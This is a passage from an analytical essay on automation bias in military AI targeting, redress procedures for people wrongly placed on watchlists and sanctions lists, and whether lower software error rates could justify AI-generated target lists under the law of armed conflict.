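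In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether 9,000 adults in nine countries could tell their own military's aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

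How often people changed an answer on an algorithm's advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Using a statistical model, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are modest, and changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since half of the advice was correct.

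Some people used the algorithm's advice well. Among those who had done poorly in practice but had the most background in AI, nearly 70% of the changes they made on its advice corrected a mistake, and the rest created one. Among poor performers with little background in AI, only about half were corrections. The advice was no better than a coin toss, so the group with the most background probably did better with it than either they or the algorithm would have alone.

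Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. On the easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9%. About half of the trials involved correct advice, which could not produce this error. Using a model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, the rate was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

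Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been tested extensively, while this information made almost no difference to the public sample. Their training may explain this, but they were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. The researchers adjusted for practice scores but could not separate the effect of training from that of the later date.

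The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates people's distrust of algorithms, because it seems to include trials in which the advice only confirmed an answer the participant already had right. Distrust can still be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

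Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. In their first experiment, 135 people acted as drone operators in a simulation. They saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian, and then had to remember which symbol had appeared with one of them. A humanoid robot, which had described itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time. Their initial answers were right in 72% of trials, but their accuracy fell to 54% after the robot disagreed.

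Participants still had some sense of when they were wrong, since accuracy would have fallen to about 46% if they had reversed their answers at random. They were also more likely to defer to the robot when they were unsure. When the robot agreed with them, those who kept their answers became considerably more confident, although its agreement was not evidence that they were right. A commander might likewise feel surer of a target because both an analyst and a program had approved it.

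Participants could not go back and check the symbol in the drone task, but they could compare the easier aircraft's visible features with a guide. That may explain part of the difference between the studies, though the talking robot may also have contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

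An experiment in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* was closer to choosing names for a list. Participants looked at scanning results for several people and tried to pick out the terrorist. Without an AI's answer, almost none of them chose person C. Among those who heard that an AI had identified C, 35% chose C, more than chose anyone else. They explained that they trusted AI, and some wrote that it did not make mistakes.

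Reviewers might become more careful if they found out about their errors, but they have few to learn from when the software is accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with those whose accuracy varied. An officer who reviews 50 names a day will see five errors a day if the error rate is 10%, but only one every 20 days if it is 0.1%. Unless somebody later tells him he approved the wrong man, he may reasonably conclude that the program is always right.

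Taking the software away may not restore a reviewer's independent judgement. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers withdrew it, and applied the same bias to ambiguous cases. An agency that wants a second opinion on a program's choices may therefore need reviewers who did not learn the job using that program.

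### Requiring a human decision

One reason to require a person to make the final decision is that someone is then responsible for it. Rahinah Ibrahim's lawyers could ask the agent who had filled in the form why she was on the No Fly List, although it took them nearly nine years to get the chance. People can also notice things that nobody designed a program to look for. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the building at Minab had become a school, and the military lawyer's objections stopped strikes that others were ready to carry out. If the West Point results are due to training, armies can also train their reviewers to do better.

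The argument against relying on human approval is that a person may keep the formal power to decide but lose much of the ability to use it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can shift the operator's attention, confidence and sense of responsibility even when the operator makes the final decision. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled military decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

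Some of these problems are organisational. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers know they may override the system, train on cases where it is wrong, and face no career penalty for refusing when their employer measures output. The officers who used Lavender described the opposite incentive. According to The Guardian, one said commanders "really shouted at us" to bring more targets.

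An ineffective review can be worse than none if it persuades outsiders that a list is safe. In the sex-check example, the army could truthfully announce that an officer had approved all 990 remaining names, although his check had lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point. He might also take the blame for a policy that his commanders had set.

Automation bias may be the wrong diagnosis for Lavender, because it is a mistake about how far to trust a machine, and the officers said they knew this one made errors. The officer who defended the practice said that in war "you're willing to take the margin of error". Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not with the operator's psychology. Training junior officers to be more sceptical would achieve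 little if their commanders had already decided that 20 seconds was enough to check a target.

A rule that a human must approve each name is still worth having, but it should specify what evidence the reviewer must examine and allow a refusal to stop the action. The Spanish police examined the evidence and rejected the match, but the FBI still arrested Mayfield 23 days later.

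## How people get wrong listings corrected

When an agency's own reviewers miss a mistake, the person it harms may be the only one with a reason to keep looking for it. Brandon Mayfield had help from lawyers, a judge and a foreign police force that identified the right man. Most people on a watchlist have no such help and depend on redress, a procedure that lets affected people ask officials to review and correct a listing or a match.

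A complete correction procedure has six parts, and few systems offer all of them. Tomas Varga, the freight broker whom an analyst confused with an arms dealer, first needs notice, because he can't contest an entry he doesn't know about. He also needs reasons specific enough to answer. He can do little more than deny a general suspicion of trafficking, but if the agency tells him that he loaded rifles in Trieste on 3 May 2018, he can produce a hotel bill from Oslo. Then he needs a chance to submit the bill, and a decision by someone independent of the analyst who made the entry. The decision needs a deadline, because an agency that never answers has in effect refused. Finally, the agency has to remove the entry from every database that copied it.

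### The US program for travellers

People who have trouble at a US airport or border can complain to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP), which the Department of Homeland Security and the State Department launched in February 2007. The FBI-run centre that keeps the terrorist watchlist then checks whether the complainant is on it or only resembles someone who is. A traveller who only resembles a listed person may receive a seven-digit number to enter when booking flights, which helps airport screeners tell the two apart.

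If a traveller who complains is on the watchlist, an analyst at the centre reviews the record and asks the nominating agency for any new information. The analyst then recommends keeping, changing or removing the record. The centre, which accepted the nomination, makes the final decision. The traveller eventually gets a letter, which may mention that the government has made any necessary changes to its records but usually neither confirms nor denies that the traveller was ever listed.

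Americans on the No Fly List have a fuller process if an airline has refused to let them board. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Khalid v. Blanche* (2026), they receive a letter confirming that they are on the list, and they can then ask for the reasons. A second letter gives those reasons and summarises the unclassified evidence, and they can reply with evidence of their own. If the centre still wants to keep them on the list, the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) reviews the file and can keep them on it, remove them or send the case back. They can challenge a final order in a federal appeals court.

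The second letter may contain very little information. The Fourth Circuit's *Long v. Bondi* (2025) describes the letter officials sent to Saadiq Long, who had served nearly eleven years in the US Air Force. They wrote that he had taken part in training that might make him a threat, and that they were concerned about his November 2015 arrest in a Turkish city near the Syrian border. Long could try to explain the arrest, but he could hardly respond to the claim about training because the officials did not specify what the training was.

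The arrest also can't be why officials first listed Long, because an airline had already told him in 2012 that he was on the No Fly List. He blames the watchlist for his detentions by foreign police. If he is right about this arrest, officials were citing a result of the listing as a reason to keep him listed.

GAO found that only nine Americans (citizens, nationals or permanent residents) asked for more information about a No Fly listing between December 2021 and September 2023. By the end of that period, officials had moved one of the nine to a less severe list, and the other eight were still waiting. One American requested a final decision from the head of the TSA and stayed on the list.

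Delay has been a problem since at least 2007, when the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the centre took 67 days on average to close a case and that the agencies had set no time limits for answering each other. In two cases the centre repeatedly asked the FBI for paperwork and got it more than 140 days after first asking. The auditors recommended time limits, and GAO was still recommending them in 2025. By that August, the agencies had fully carried out only one of GAO's 24 recommendations. Complainants who also file a lawsuit may get a faster answer, because the centre then gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any new information that might affect the person's status.

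A decision in the complainant's favour also takes time to reach every system. In one case that the inspector general's office examined, the border agency took more than 130 days to make a correction the centre had requested. A traveller could have kept being stopped during that time.

The program does correct errors. In November 2005 the FBI closed a preliminary investigation after finding that a person had no link to terrorism, but it didn't tell the centre. The person complained, and the centre removed the entry in January 2006. Auditors also checked 20 complaint files and concluded that the centre had followed its procedures and reached an appropriate result in all of them.

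### What the complaint figures measure

Three sets of figures seem to give very different pictures of the watchlist. The centre changed or removed a record in response to 45% of the complaints it closed between January 2005 and February 2007. Of 289 watchlist-related complaints from Americans between December 2021 and September 2023, 88 (30%) ended in removal. Of 370 people who in 2022 believed they were on the watchlist, only nine (about 2%) were.

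The last figure shows how often people are right when they suspect that they are on the list. They are usually wrong, because officials also stop travellers at random, for customs reasons or because of a shared name. The figure doesn't show whether the nine belonged on the list. The other two figures instead describe complaints that staff had already connected to the watchlist, most of which came from people who were on it.

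| Outcome of the complaint | 2005–2007 | 2021–2023, Americans only |
|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist, no change | 136 | 171 |
| On the watchlist, removed | 76 | 88 |
| On the watchlist, record modified or status downgraded | 97 | 9 |
| Not on the watchlist, mistaken for someone who was | 52 | 21 |
| Unrelated to the watchlist | 27 | Not counted |
| Total | 388 | 289 |
| Removals as a share of complainants on the watchlist | 25% | 33% |

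The 45% combines the 76 removals with 97 modifications. A modification could correct a birth date, or it could leave the complainant worse off, for example by moving them from the Selectee List to the No Fly List. The later figures count only downgrades in status, which partly explains why that row is so much smaller. The two periods look similar if only removals are counted. Among complainants who were on the list, a quarter came off it in the first period and a third in the second.

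According to Just Security, the privacy board's 2025 report found that officials removed about a third of the 268 listed Americans who complained in 2022 and 2023. The board and GAO seem to have counted the same cases, so this is probably not a fourth independent figure. Subtracting the 21 people who were not on the watchlist from GAO's 289 also leaves 268, and 88 is about a third of that.

None of these percentages is the watchlist's error rate, because the people who complain are not a random sample of the people on it. If the 268 complainants were typical of the roughly 6,000 Americans on the watchlist, the government would remove about 2,000 people after reviewing every file. But if people who didn't belong on the list were between four and five times as likely to complain as people who did, a list with only 600 wrong or outdated entries would produce the same 268 complaints and 88 removals.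 The true number could also be higher than 2,000 if innocent people are less likely to realise they are listed.

A check from the 2007 audit suggests that people who complain may not be very different from others on the watchlist. The centre had also reviewed 76 cases without a complaint, often because a newspaper had reported that someone couldn't fly. Of the 32 people who turned out to be on the watchlist, the centre removed or modified the records of 16, or 50%, compared with 56% among listed people who did complain. But the sample is small, and people whose trouble reaches a newspaper aren't typical of the list either.

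The outcome of a review is also an imperfect measure of error. Some of the removals between 2005 and 2007 were already under way when the person complained, and the centre did not record which ones. A removal may mean that the listing was wrong from the start, or that the person has since cut ties with a suspect. A "no change" outcome means only that the same government that listed the person still thinks the evidence meets a low standard.

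### Whether to tell people they are listed

Ordinary complainants lack notice, the first of the six parts, so they must argue against accusations they can only guess at. In its January 2025 report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended that the government tell Americans they are on the Selectee List if screeners have sent them for extra inspection several times and they have filed a complaint. The board also suggested that the government consider letting lawyers with security clearances see the classified evidence. One member, Travis LeBlanc, wanted to extend redress to citizens of other countries, particularly close allies. Another, Beth Williams, dissented from the recommendation on disclosure.

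According to GAO, the government defends secrecy on the grounds that confirming a listing could reveal how investigators found someone. Suspects who knew they were on the list could also change their behaviour, avoid detection and destroy evidence. The policy has to cover people who are not on the list too, because if officials told those people they were not listed, a refusal to answer would confirm that someone was.

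The figure of nine in 370 gives this argument some support. If people who suspect they are on the watchlist are nearly always wrong, a real plotter would learn something from official confirmation that repeated searches had not revealed. But the board's proposal covers a narrower group. Someone pulled aside on five consecutive trips has much better grounds for suspicion than someone searched once, and so would learn less from confirmation.

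The government also confirms No Fly listings already to Americans who complain after being refused boarding, although it considers these people more dangerous than those on the Selectee List. It can defend treating the lists differently because a bag search is easier to disguise than a refused boarding. But the No Fly procedure shows that officials can confirm a listing while withholding the evidence behind it. For Americans whom screeners have repeatedly stopped, the board's proposal seems worth the fairly small loss of secrecy. It would not help people who are rarely searched, and notice without usable reasons might not help a person like Long much.

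The proposal has lost most of its advocates. President Trump dismissed the board's Democratic members, including LeBlanc, within days of the report. According to Nextgov, Williams is the only remaining member.

### What the courts have changed

Americans on the No Fly List get their two letters because of a lawsuit. Under the old system, everyone received a letter that didn't confirm whether they were on the list. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon ruled that this violated the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before the government takes away someone's liberty. The government introduced the current No Fly procedure in 2015, and the Ninth Circuit accepted it in 2019.

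People on the wider watchlist have not won the same rights. In *Elhady v. Kable*, a trial judge in Virginia ruled in 2019 that the redress available to 23 American citizens was inadequate. The Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in 2021. It held that delays and searches at airports and borders were not severe enough to trigger the right to due process, and that sharing a person's watchlist status within the government was not enough either. Redress in the United States therefore depends on how severe the visible consequence is, and people whom officers search and question on every trip are not entitled to the explanation owed to people who can't fly.

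For years the government could also end a lawsuit by removing the plaintiff from the No Fly List. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, says that FBI agents told him in Sudan that he was on the list and offered to help him get off it if he would inform on members of his mosque in Portland. He refused. According to his complaint, the United Arab Emirates later detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request, and he then lived in Sweden until 2015 because he couldn't fly home. The government removed him from the list in 2016 and asked the courts to dismiss his case because he was no longer on it.

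In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Fikre's lawsuit over his No Fly List placement could continue, even though the government had promised not to relist him based on "currently available information". The promise did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things in future, such as attending the same mosque. Howe (2024) explains in *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward* that defendants could otherwise stop the challenged conduct, wait for the court to dismiss the case and then start again.

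A silent removal can also leave the original error in other agencies' files. The ruling, which came eight years after Fikre's removal, only allowed his case to continue. It did not decide whether the government had been wrong to list him or require the government to explain its actions.

Long's case shows how slow correction can be. He sued in 2015, and ten years later no court had decided whether he belonged on the No Fly List or the wider watchlist. Officials reaffirmed his No Fly listing in 2019 and then removed him before the appeals court could rule, so the court treated that part of the case as over. After the Fikre decision, the Fourth Circuit revived that part in August 2025. It also let him continue his challenge to the wider watchlist, because the TSA had refused him credentials he needed for his work as a truck driver. Police in Oklahoma City had stopped him five times in about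 three months because of his watchlist status, until the city agreed in court not to stop anyone for that reason alone.

A ruling in April 2026 made challenges harder for people still on the No Fly List. Saad Bin Khalid, an American citizen, tried to contest both his No Fly listing and his place on the wider watchlist. These disputes go to different courts. Only an appeals court can overturn a No Fly order by the head of the TSA, but in such a case it can't give orders to the centre that keeps the watchlist. A trial court can review the centre's actions. However, everyone on the No Fly List must also be on the watchlist, so a trial judge who took Khalid off the watchlist would also cancel the No Fly order. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the trial court could not hear his watchlist claim while that order stood, and it rejected his challenge to the order the same day.

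Long can pursue his watchlist claim because officials took him off the No Fly List. Khalid cannot, even though officials treat him as more dangerous and the listing harms him more. One of the three judges dissented. *D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals keeps U.S. citizen on “no-fly” list* (2026), from Papers, Please!, a group that campaigns for the freedom to travel, concludes that the two decisions denied Khalid any meaningful review. That is fair for his watchlist claim but overstates the legal record on the No Fly List, where he received a reasoned order and an appeals court ruled against his challenge to it.

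### Getting off a sanctions list

People on a sanctions list at least know that they have something to contest. Their main difficulty has been finding someone independent to decide.

The leading case concerns Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN Security Council listed in October 2001 as an associate of al-Qaeda. The European Union copied the entry and froze his assets without giving him reasons or a hearing. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that European courts must protect basic rights even when the EU is carrying out a UN decision. It annulled the freeze on Kadi but left it in force for three months so the EU could fix its procedure. The European Commission sent him a short summary of reasons, considered his reply and listed him again.

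A lower EU court annulled the second listing in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in July 2013. It held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid factual basis. If the authorities withhold evidence from the court, the court must decide without it. None of the allegations against Kadi passed this test.

By then the UN had removed him, in October 2012, but the United States kept him on its list until November 2014. If the accusation was unfounded from the start, three authorities repeated it for more than a decade, and each corrected its list on a different date.

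The first Kadi judgment put pressure on the Security Council, because European states could not obey both the UN and their own courts. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests from people on its ISIL and al-Qaeda list. The Ombudsperson spends four months gathering information from governments and two months in discussion with the petitioner, and can extend each period by two months. The test is whether there is enough information today to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. A petitioner can therefore succeed by showing that the accusation was false or is out of date.

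Since 2011, a name that the Ombudsperson recommends removing has come off the list 60 days after the committee finishes considering the case, unless all fifteen members agree to keep it or one of them refers the matter to the full Security Council. This reverses the rule for adding a name, which requires that no member object. A case takes most of a year if nothing delays it. The office took up roughly a hundred petitions in its first dozen years, and a clear majority of those it completed ended in removal. As with the US complaints, the removal rate is not the list's error rate, since people with strong cases have more reason to apply.

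The office can't force a government to show it classified evidence, and it isn't open to people on the UN's other sanctions lists. The post also stood empty for almost a year in 2017 and 2018, which held up pending cases.

In the United States, a sanctioned person petitions OFAC, the Treasury office that made the listing, for removal. Petitioners can submit evidence, answer questions and propose changes, such as selling a company or resigning from a board. OFAC has no fixed deadline, and a petition can take years. A petitioner can sue, but judges defer heavily to the agency, as they did in the metals traders' case.

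The EU gives reasons for its listings, reviews most of them every six or twelve months, and lets people challenge them directly in court. But the EU may have replaced a listing by the time the court rules on it. If a court needs two years to judge a decision that lasts six months, a person can win every case and remain listed throughout. In April 2024 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had put the Russian bankers Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven on the sanctions list in February 2022 and kept them there until March 2023. It found too little evidence for any of the stated reasons. Both men stayed on the list because the EU had renewed their listings in separate decisions that the ruling did not cover.

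| System | Notice and reasons | Who decides | Deadline | What a successful person may still face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US watchlist, ordinary complaint | Neither | The centre that keeps the list | None overall | Old records at other agencies |
| US No Fly List, Americans refused boarding | Both, after a complaint | The head of the TSA, then an appeals court | None overall | A place on the wider watchlist |
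| UN list for ISIL and al-Qaeda | Public entry with a summary | The committee, usually bound by the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove | Months, for each stage | Separate US or EU listings |
| US sanctions | Public entry, with limited reasons | OFAC, then a deferential court | None | Foreign listings |
| EU sanctions | Public entry with stated reasons | EU governments, then a court that tests the evidence | Regular reviews, but slow courts | A renewed listing on the same or new grounds |

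The watchlist and sanctions procedures differ most in whether they disclose a listing. They share a weakness in the last column, because no authority can order all the others to correct their copies.

### People whom redress cannot reach

Even a fair procedure corrects only the errors that someone brings to it. Suppose a list contains 1,000 wrong entries, 30% of the people concerned find out, 20% of those complain, and reviewers decide half of the complaints correctly. The procedure then corrects 30 entries and leaves 970. Perfect reviewers would correct only 30 more. If everyone were told instead, and people complained at the same rate, the procedure would correct 100 entries.

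An agency can help some of the others without waiting for them to come forward. The watchlist centre records every possible match that screeners refer to it, even when it clears the person. In 2007, the inspector general's office recommended that a certain number of encounters automatically trigger a full review of the watchlist entry. Such a review might help a traveller whom officers kept confusing with a suspect, even if the traveller never knew that a watchlist was the cause.

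The TRIP program also covers only travel problems. According to Just Security, people attribute other harms to the watchlist, including frozen bank accounts. Someone who loses a job after an FBI agent calls the employer, as Long says happened to him, has no travel problem to report. Foreigners can complain to TRIP, but the government will not confirm even a No Fly listing to them.

After a military strike, there may be no real procedure for correcting an error. On the night of 26 October 2019, US forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha, where the leader of the Islamic State, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, was hiding. During the raid, American aircraft fired on a van, killing two men and maiming a third, a farm worker named Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat said that all three were civilians with no connection to Baghdadi. The US military maintained that the van had approached its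 forces in a way that showed hostile intent, and it rejected Barakat's claim for compensation.

Nothing public suggests that Barakat was on a target list. Baghdadi was the target, and American forces apparently decided within moments that the men in the van were a threat, so even an accurate list would not have protected Barakat. His claim still shows what someone listed by mistake could expect, because the same options would apply.

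Those options are narrow. The US law that lets foreigners claim for damage by American forces excludes combat damage. The Pentagon can pay civilians harmed by its operations, and Congress has authorised up to $3 million a year for these payments, but they are gestures of sympathy and nobody has a right to one. The military decides whether its own strike harmed a civilian, using evidence the claimant usually can't see, and the claimant can't appeal to an independent body.

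Barakat survived and could describe what he had been doing in the van. If he had been killed along with the two men beside him, the military's account of the three men's intentions might have been the only one.

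## Whether a lower error rate would justify AI-generated target lists

Redress cannot help someone a strike has killed, so a defence of AI-generated target lists has to rest on what happens before the attack. Defenders make a serious argument that people already choose targets and often choose wrongly, so if software made fewer mistakes, refusing to use it would lead to more innocent deaths.

Jack Shanahan, a former senior Air Force officer who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made part of this case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a panel discussion held in mid-2026. He said that people tend to overlook human mistakes, and that he had sometimes felt the Pentagon was setting a higher bar for machines. Another panellist, Steven Feldstein, made a comparison with self-driving cars, which he thinks are probably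 far safer than human drivers but face much stricter expectations. Neither man defended lists that nobody reviews. Combined with points that other defenders make, the full argument has four premises:

1. The system makes fewer mistakes per name than analysts do.
2. Its error rate meets the legal and moral standard for attack.
3. Producing many more names does not change that judgement.
4. Later checks remove most of the remaining errors.

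If all four premises are true, an army may attack the people on the list, and perhaps should prefer the list to its analysts' own choices. The premise about later checks is partly a fallback, since those checks might lower the error rate enough to justify an attack if the system's own rate is too high.

### Whether software errs less than analysts

The defenders' best evidence is how often people misidentify targets. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 real incidents analysed by CNA, an American research organisation. In about half of the incidents in Afghanistan, US forces had mistaken the civilians themselves for the target, an error that a more precise bomb does not prevent. The forces had assumed that civilians usually died because they were near a genuine military target.

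Lewis and Ilachinski suggest, for example, that software could warn a drone crew that the vehicle they are following is no longer the one they started with, or compare the images that planners used with more recent ones and point out new cars beside a building. These are proposals, not test results. The figure of one half is a share of the incidents that harmed civilians, so it isn't the analysts' error rate. Calculating that rate would also require the number of strikes that hit the right people.

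Software can also notice things that people miss. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss Manson's history of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that started by using AI to search drone footage. Manson says Maven began to pick out people whom human screeners had not seen. This is evidence that Maven was more sensitive than the screeners, but the defenders' premise is about precision.

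According to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Maven detected Barakat Ahmad Barakat's van during the 2019 Barisha raid after human observers had missed it, and the ground commander then called in a strike on it. The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was about who was inside, and software that finds more vehicles gives commanders more opportunities to make that mistake.

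Nobody has published a comparison of software and analysts on the same cases, which is the main objection to the premise that software makes fewer errors. Feldstein said that US forces had carried out more than 13,000 AI-assisted strikes on Iran in about 38 days, but that he did not know the error rate. Shanahan agreed that the military should compare how well people alone, machines alone and the two together perform.

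A fair comparison must give the analyst and the program the same candidates to assess. An analyst who spends weeks on a senior commander with a thick file has an easier task than a program that scores thousands of junior members about whom the army knows little. Error rates also depend on location. Manson describes an argument for accepting less accurate software at sea, in an area that civilian ships have had time to leave. Nearly everything left there would belong to the enemy, so even a crude detector would mostly flag enemy targets, whereas over a city it would mostly flag civilians.

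To calculate how often its targeting software is wrong, the US military would need to know which strikes used it, and it may not have those records. Airwars (2026) investigated a February 2024 strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior American official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. But a spokesperson told Airwars that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes.

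### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from Somalia, where Maven's image-recognition software arrived at a base used by US special forces in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published jointly with The Intercept in November 2026, uses Airwars records to compare the two years before the software arrived with the two years after. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row follows from the first two.

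| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum death toll more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about nine in 64 to at least 31 in 153. Chance alone would produce a gap of roughly that size about a quarter of the time.

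Several policies changed in the same period. The Intercept (2019) describes how President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which lifted the requirement that commanders have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. The March designation came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period already includes some strikes under looser rules. Shabibi acknowledges these factors and considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

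The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American forces killed between 91 and 167 civilians from 2007 to late 2025. That range covers only incidents that the US military has confirmed or that Airwars rates as "fair", meaning it found at least two credible sources (The Intercept, 2020). The 104 deaths in Shabibi's four years already exceed the low end of the range for almost nineteen years, so Shabibi's analysis probably includes some reports with weaker support. The US military had accepted responsibility for only five deaths. A defender using the official count and a critic using Airwars' count would calculate very different error rates for the same strikes.

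Even perfect counts would not measure mistakes per name, because a strike can hit the right militant and also kill his passengers. The software was also much more primitive than today's. According to Manson's book, the first Maven models sometimes correctly detected fewer than 10% of objects in unfamiliar terrain. Those scores are now out of date, and the Somali experience largely is too.

The Somali figures therefore support Shabibi's narrower conclusion that there is no evidence Maven made strikes safer, but they don't show that it made them deadlier. The looser rules could be masking an improvement in accuracy, though Maven's defenders would need other data to demonstrate it.

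### What the law requires when there is doubt

Even if better data showed that a system is wrong about only 1% of the people it lists, whether an army may attack them would depend on two rules in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50, a person must be considered a civilian in case of doubt. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

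Taken literally, the rule about doubt would forbid almost every attack, since soldiers are rarely completely certain. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that armies may sometimes attack despite some doubt, because states have always behaved this way. They point out that neither the Protocol nor the Red Cross commentary on it specifies how much doubt is too much. They use formulas to show how the relevant factors interact, but deliberately don't name a threshold.

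Governments and courts have expressed the required certainty in words rather than percentages. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available information. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable to believe the person was a combatant. American rules of engagement have often required "reasonable certainty" that a target is legitimate. The near-certainty rule that once applied in Somalia was a stricter standard that the US government had adopted as policy.

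| List | Usual test for adding a name | Effect of remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| US terrorist watchlist | Reasonable suspicion | Officials may still list the person |
| Sanctions lists | "Reason to believe" (US) or "reasonable grounds to suspect" (UK) | Officials may still list the person |
| Target list, under the Protocol | Reasonable belief that the person is a lawful target, after all feasible checks | The army must treat the person as a civilian |

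The defenders can fairly say that most people would call a 99% chance "reasonable certainty", and many would call it near certainty. They can add that holding back from a strike can also lead to deaths. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, says restrictive rules led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He asks how many people died as a result.

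The law applies to each attack, but an error rate is an average over the whole list. If a list has 1,000 names, and the evidence is conclusive against 980 of them and no better than a coin toss against the other 20, about ten names will be wrong, an error rate of 1%. The army would have good grounds to attack the 980 but no lawful basis for attacking the 20. A commander who knows only the error rate can't tell which group a person belongs to.

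The duty to verify targets also doesn't depend on the error rate. If an officer could remove half of the remaining errors by making a phone call before each strike, and had time to do so, the army would break Article 57 by not making the calls, however low the error rate was. A list with more errors might be lawful if nobody could feasibly have checked it further. Software can help an army meet this duty, but it can also require the army to check more, because once a program can quickly compare a target with recent images, it is harder to argue that checking them wasn't feasible.

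Lawyers also disagree about which listings count as errors. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an army may target members of an armed group at any time only if their continuous function involves combat. Schmitt and Schauss, like many governments, think that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target. Suppose 990 of 1,000 listed people belong to such a group, but 200 of those members are cooks and clerks. The error rate is 1% on the broader view and 21% on the narrower one.

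The moral standard is harder to state, but a simple calculation shows that an error rate acceptable for one person on a list can be too high for another. Suppose the harm of killing an innocent person is ten times the benefit of killing an enemy commander. A strike on the supposed commander is then worth the risk only if the chance of having the right man exceeds 10 in 11, about 91%. If killing a junior fighter brings a tenth of the benefit, the chance must exceed 100 in 101, just over 99%, and a list with 1% errors would narrowly fail. Amy McAuliffe, a former CIA official on the Council on Foreign Relations panel, raised a similar distinction between a senior Hamas official and someone who runs errands. Many people would reject this weighing and demand more certainty than it requires, because an innocent person has done nothing to lose the right not to be killed.

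### From 50 names to 37,000

If analysts produce 50 names a year with a 5% error rate, they get 2.5 names wrong on average. A program with a 1% error rate that produces 37,000 names, the reported peak of Lavender's list, would get 370 wrong. Its error rate is one-fifth of the analysts' rate, but it makes 148 times as many mistakes. To keep the total at 2.5, it would have to be wrong about only one name in 14,800.

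Defenders answer that the larger list also contains 36,630 correct names, and that if a given level of certainty justifies attacking one enemy fighter, it should justify attacking the next. A surgeon who reduces the death rate of an operation from 5% to 1% ought to treat more patients, even if total deaths rise. The comparison is imperfect because patients accept the risk of surgery in the hope of a cure, while civilians on a target list have not agreed to any risk.

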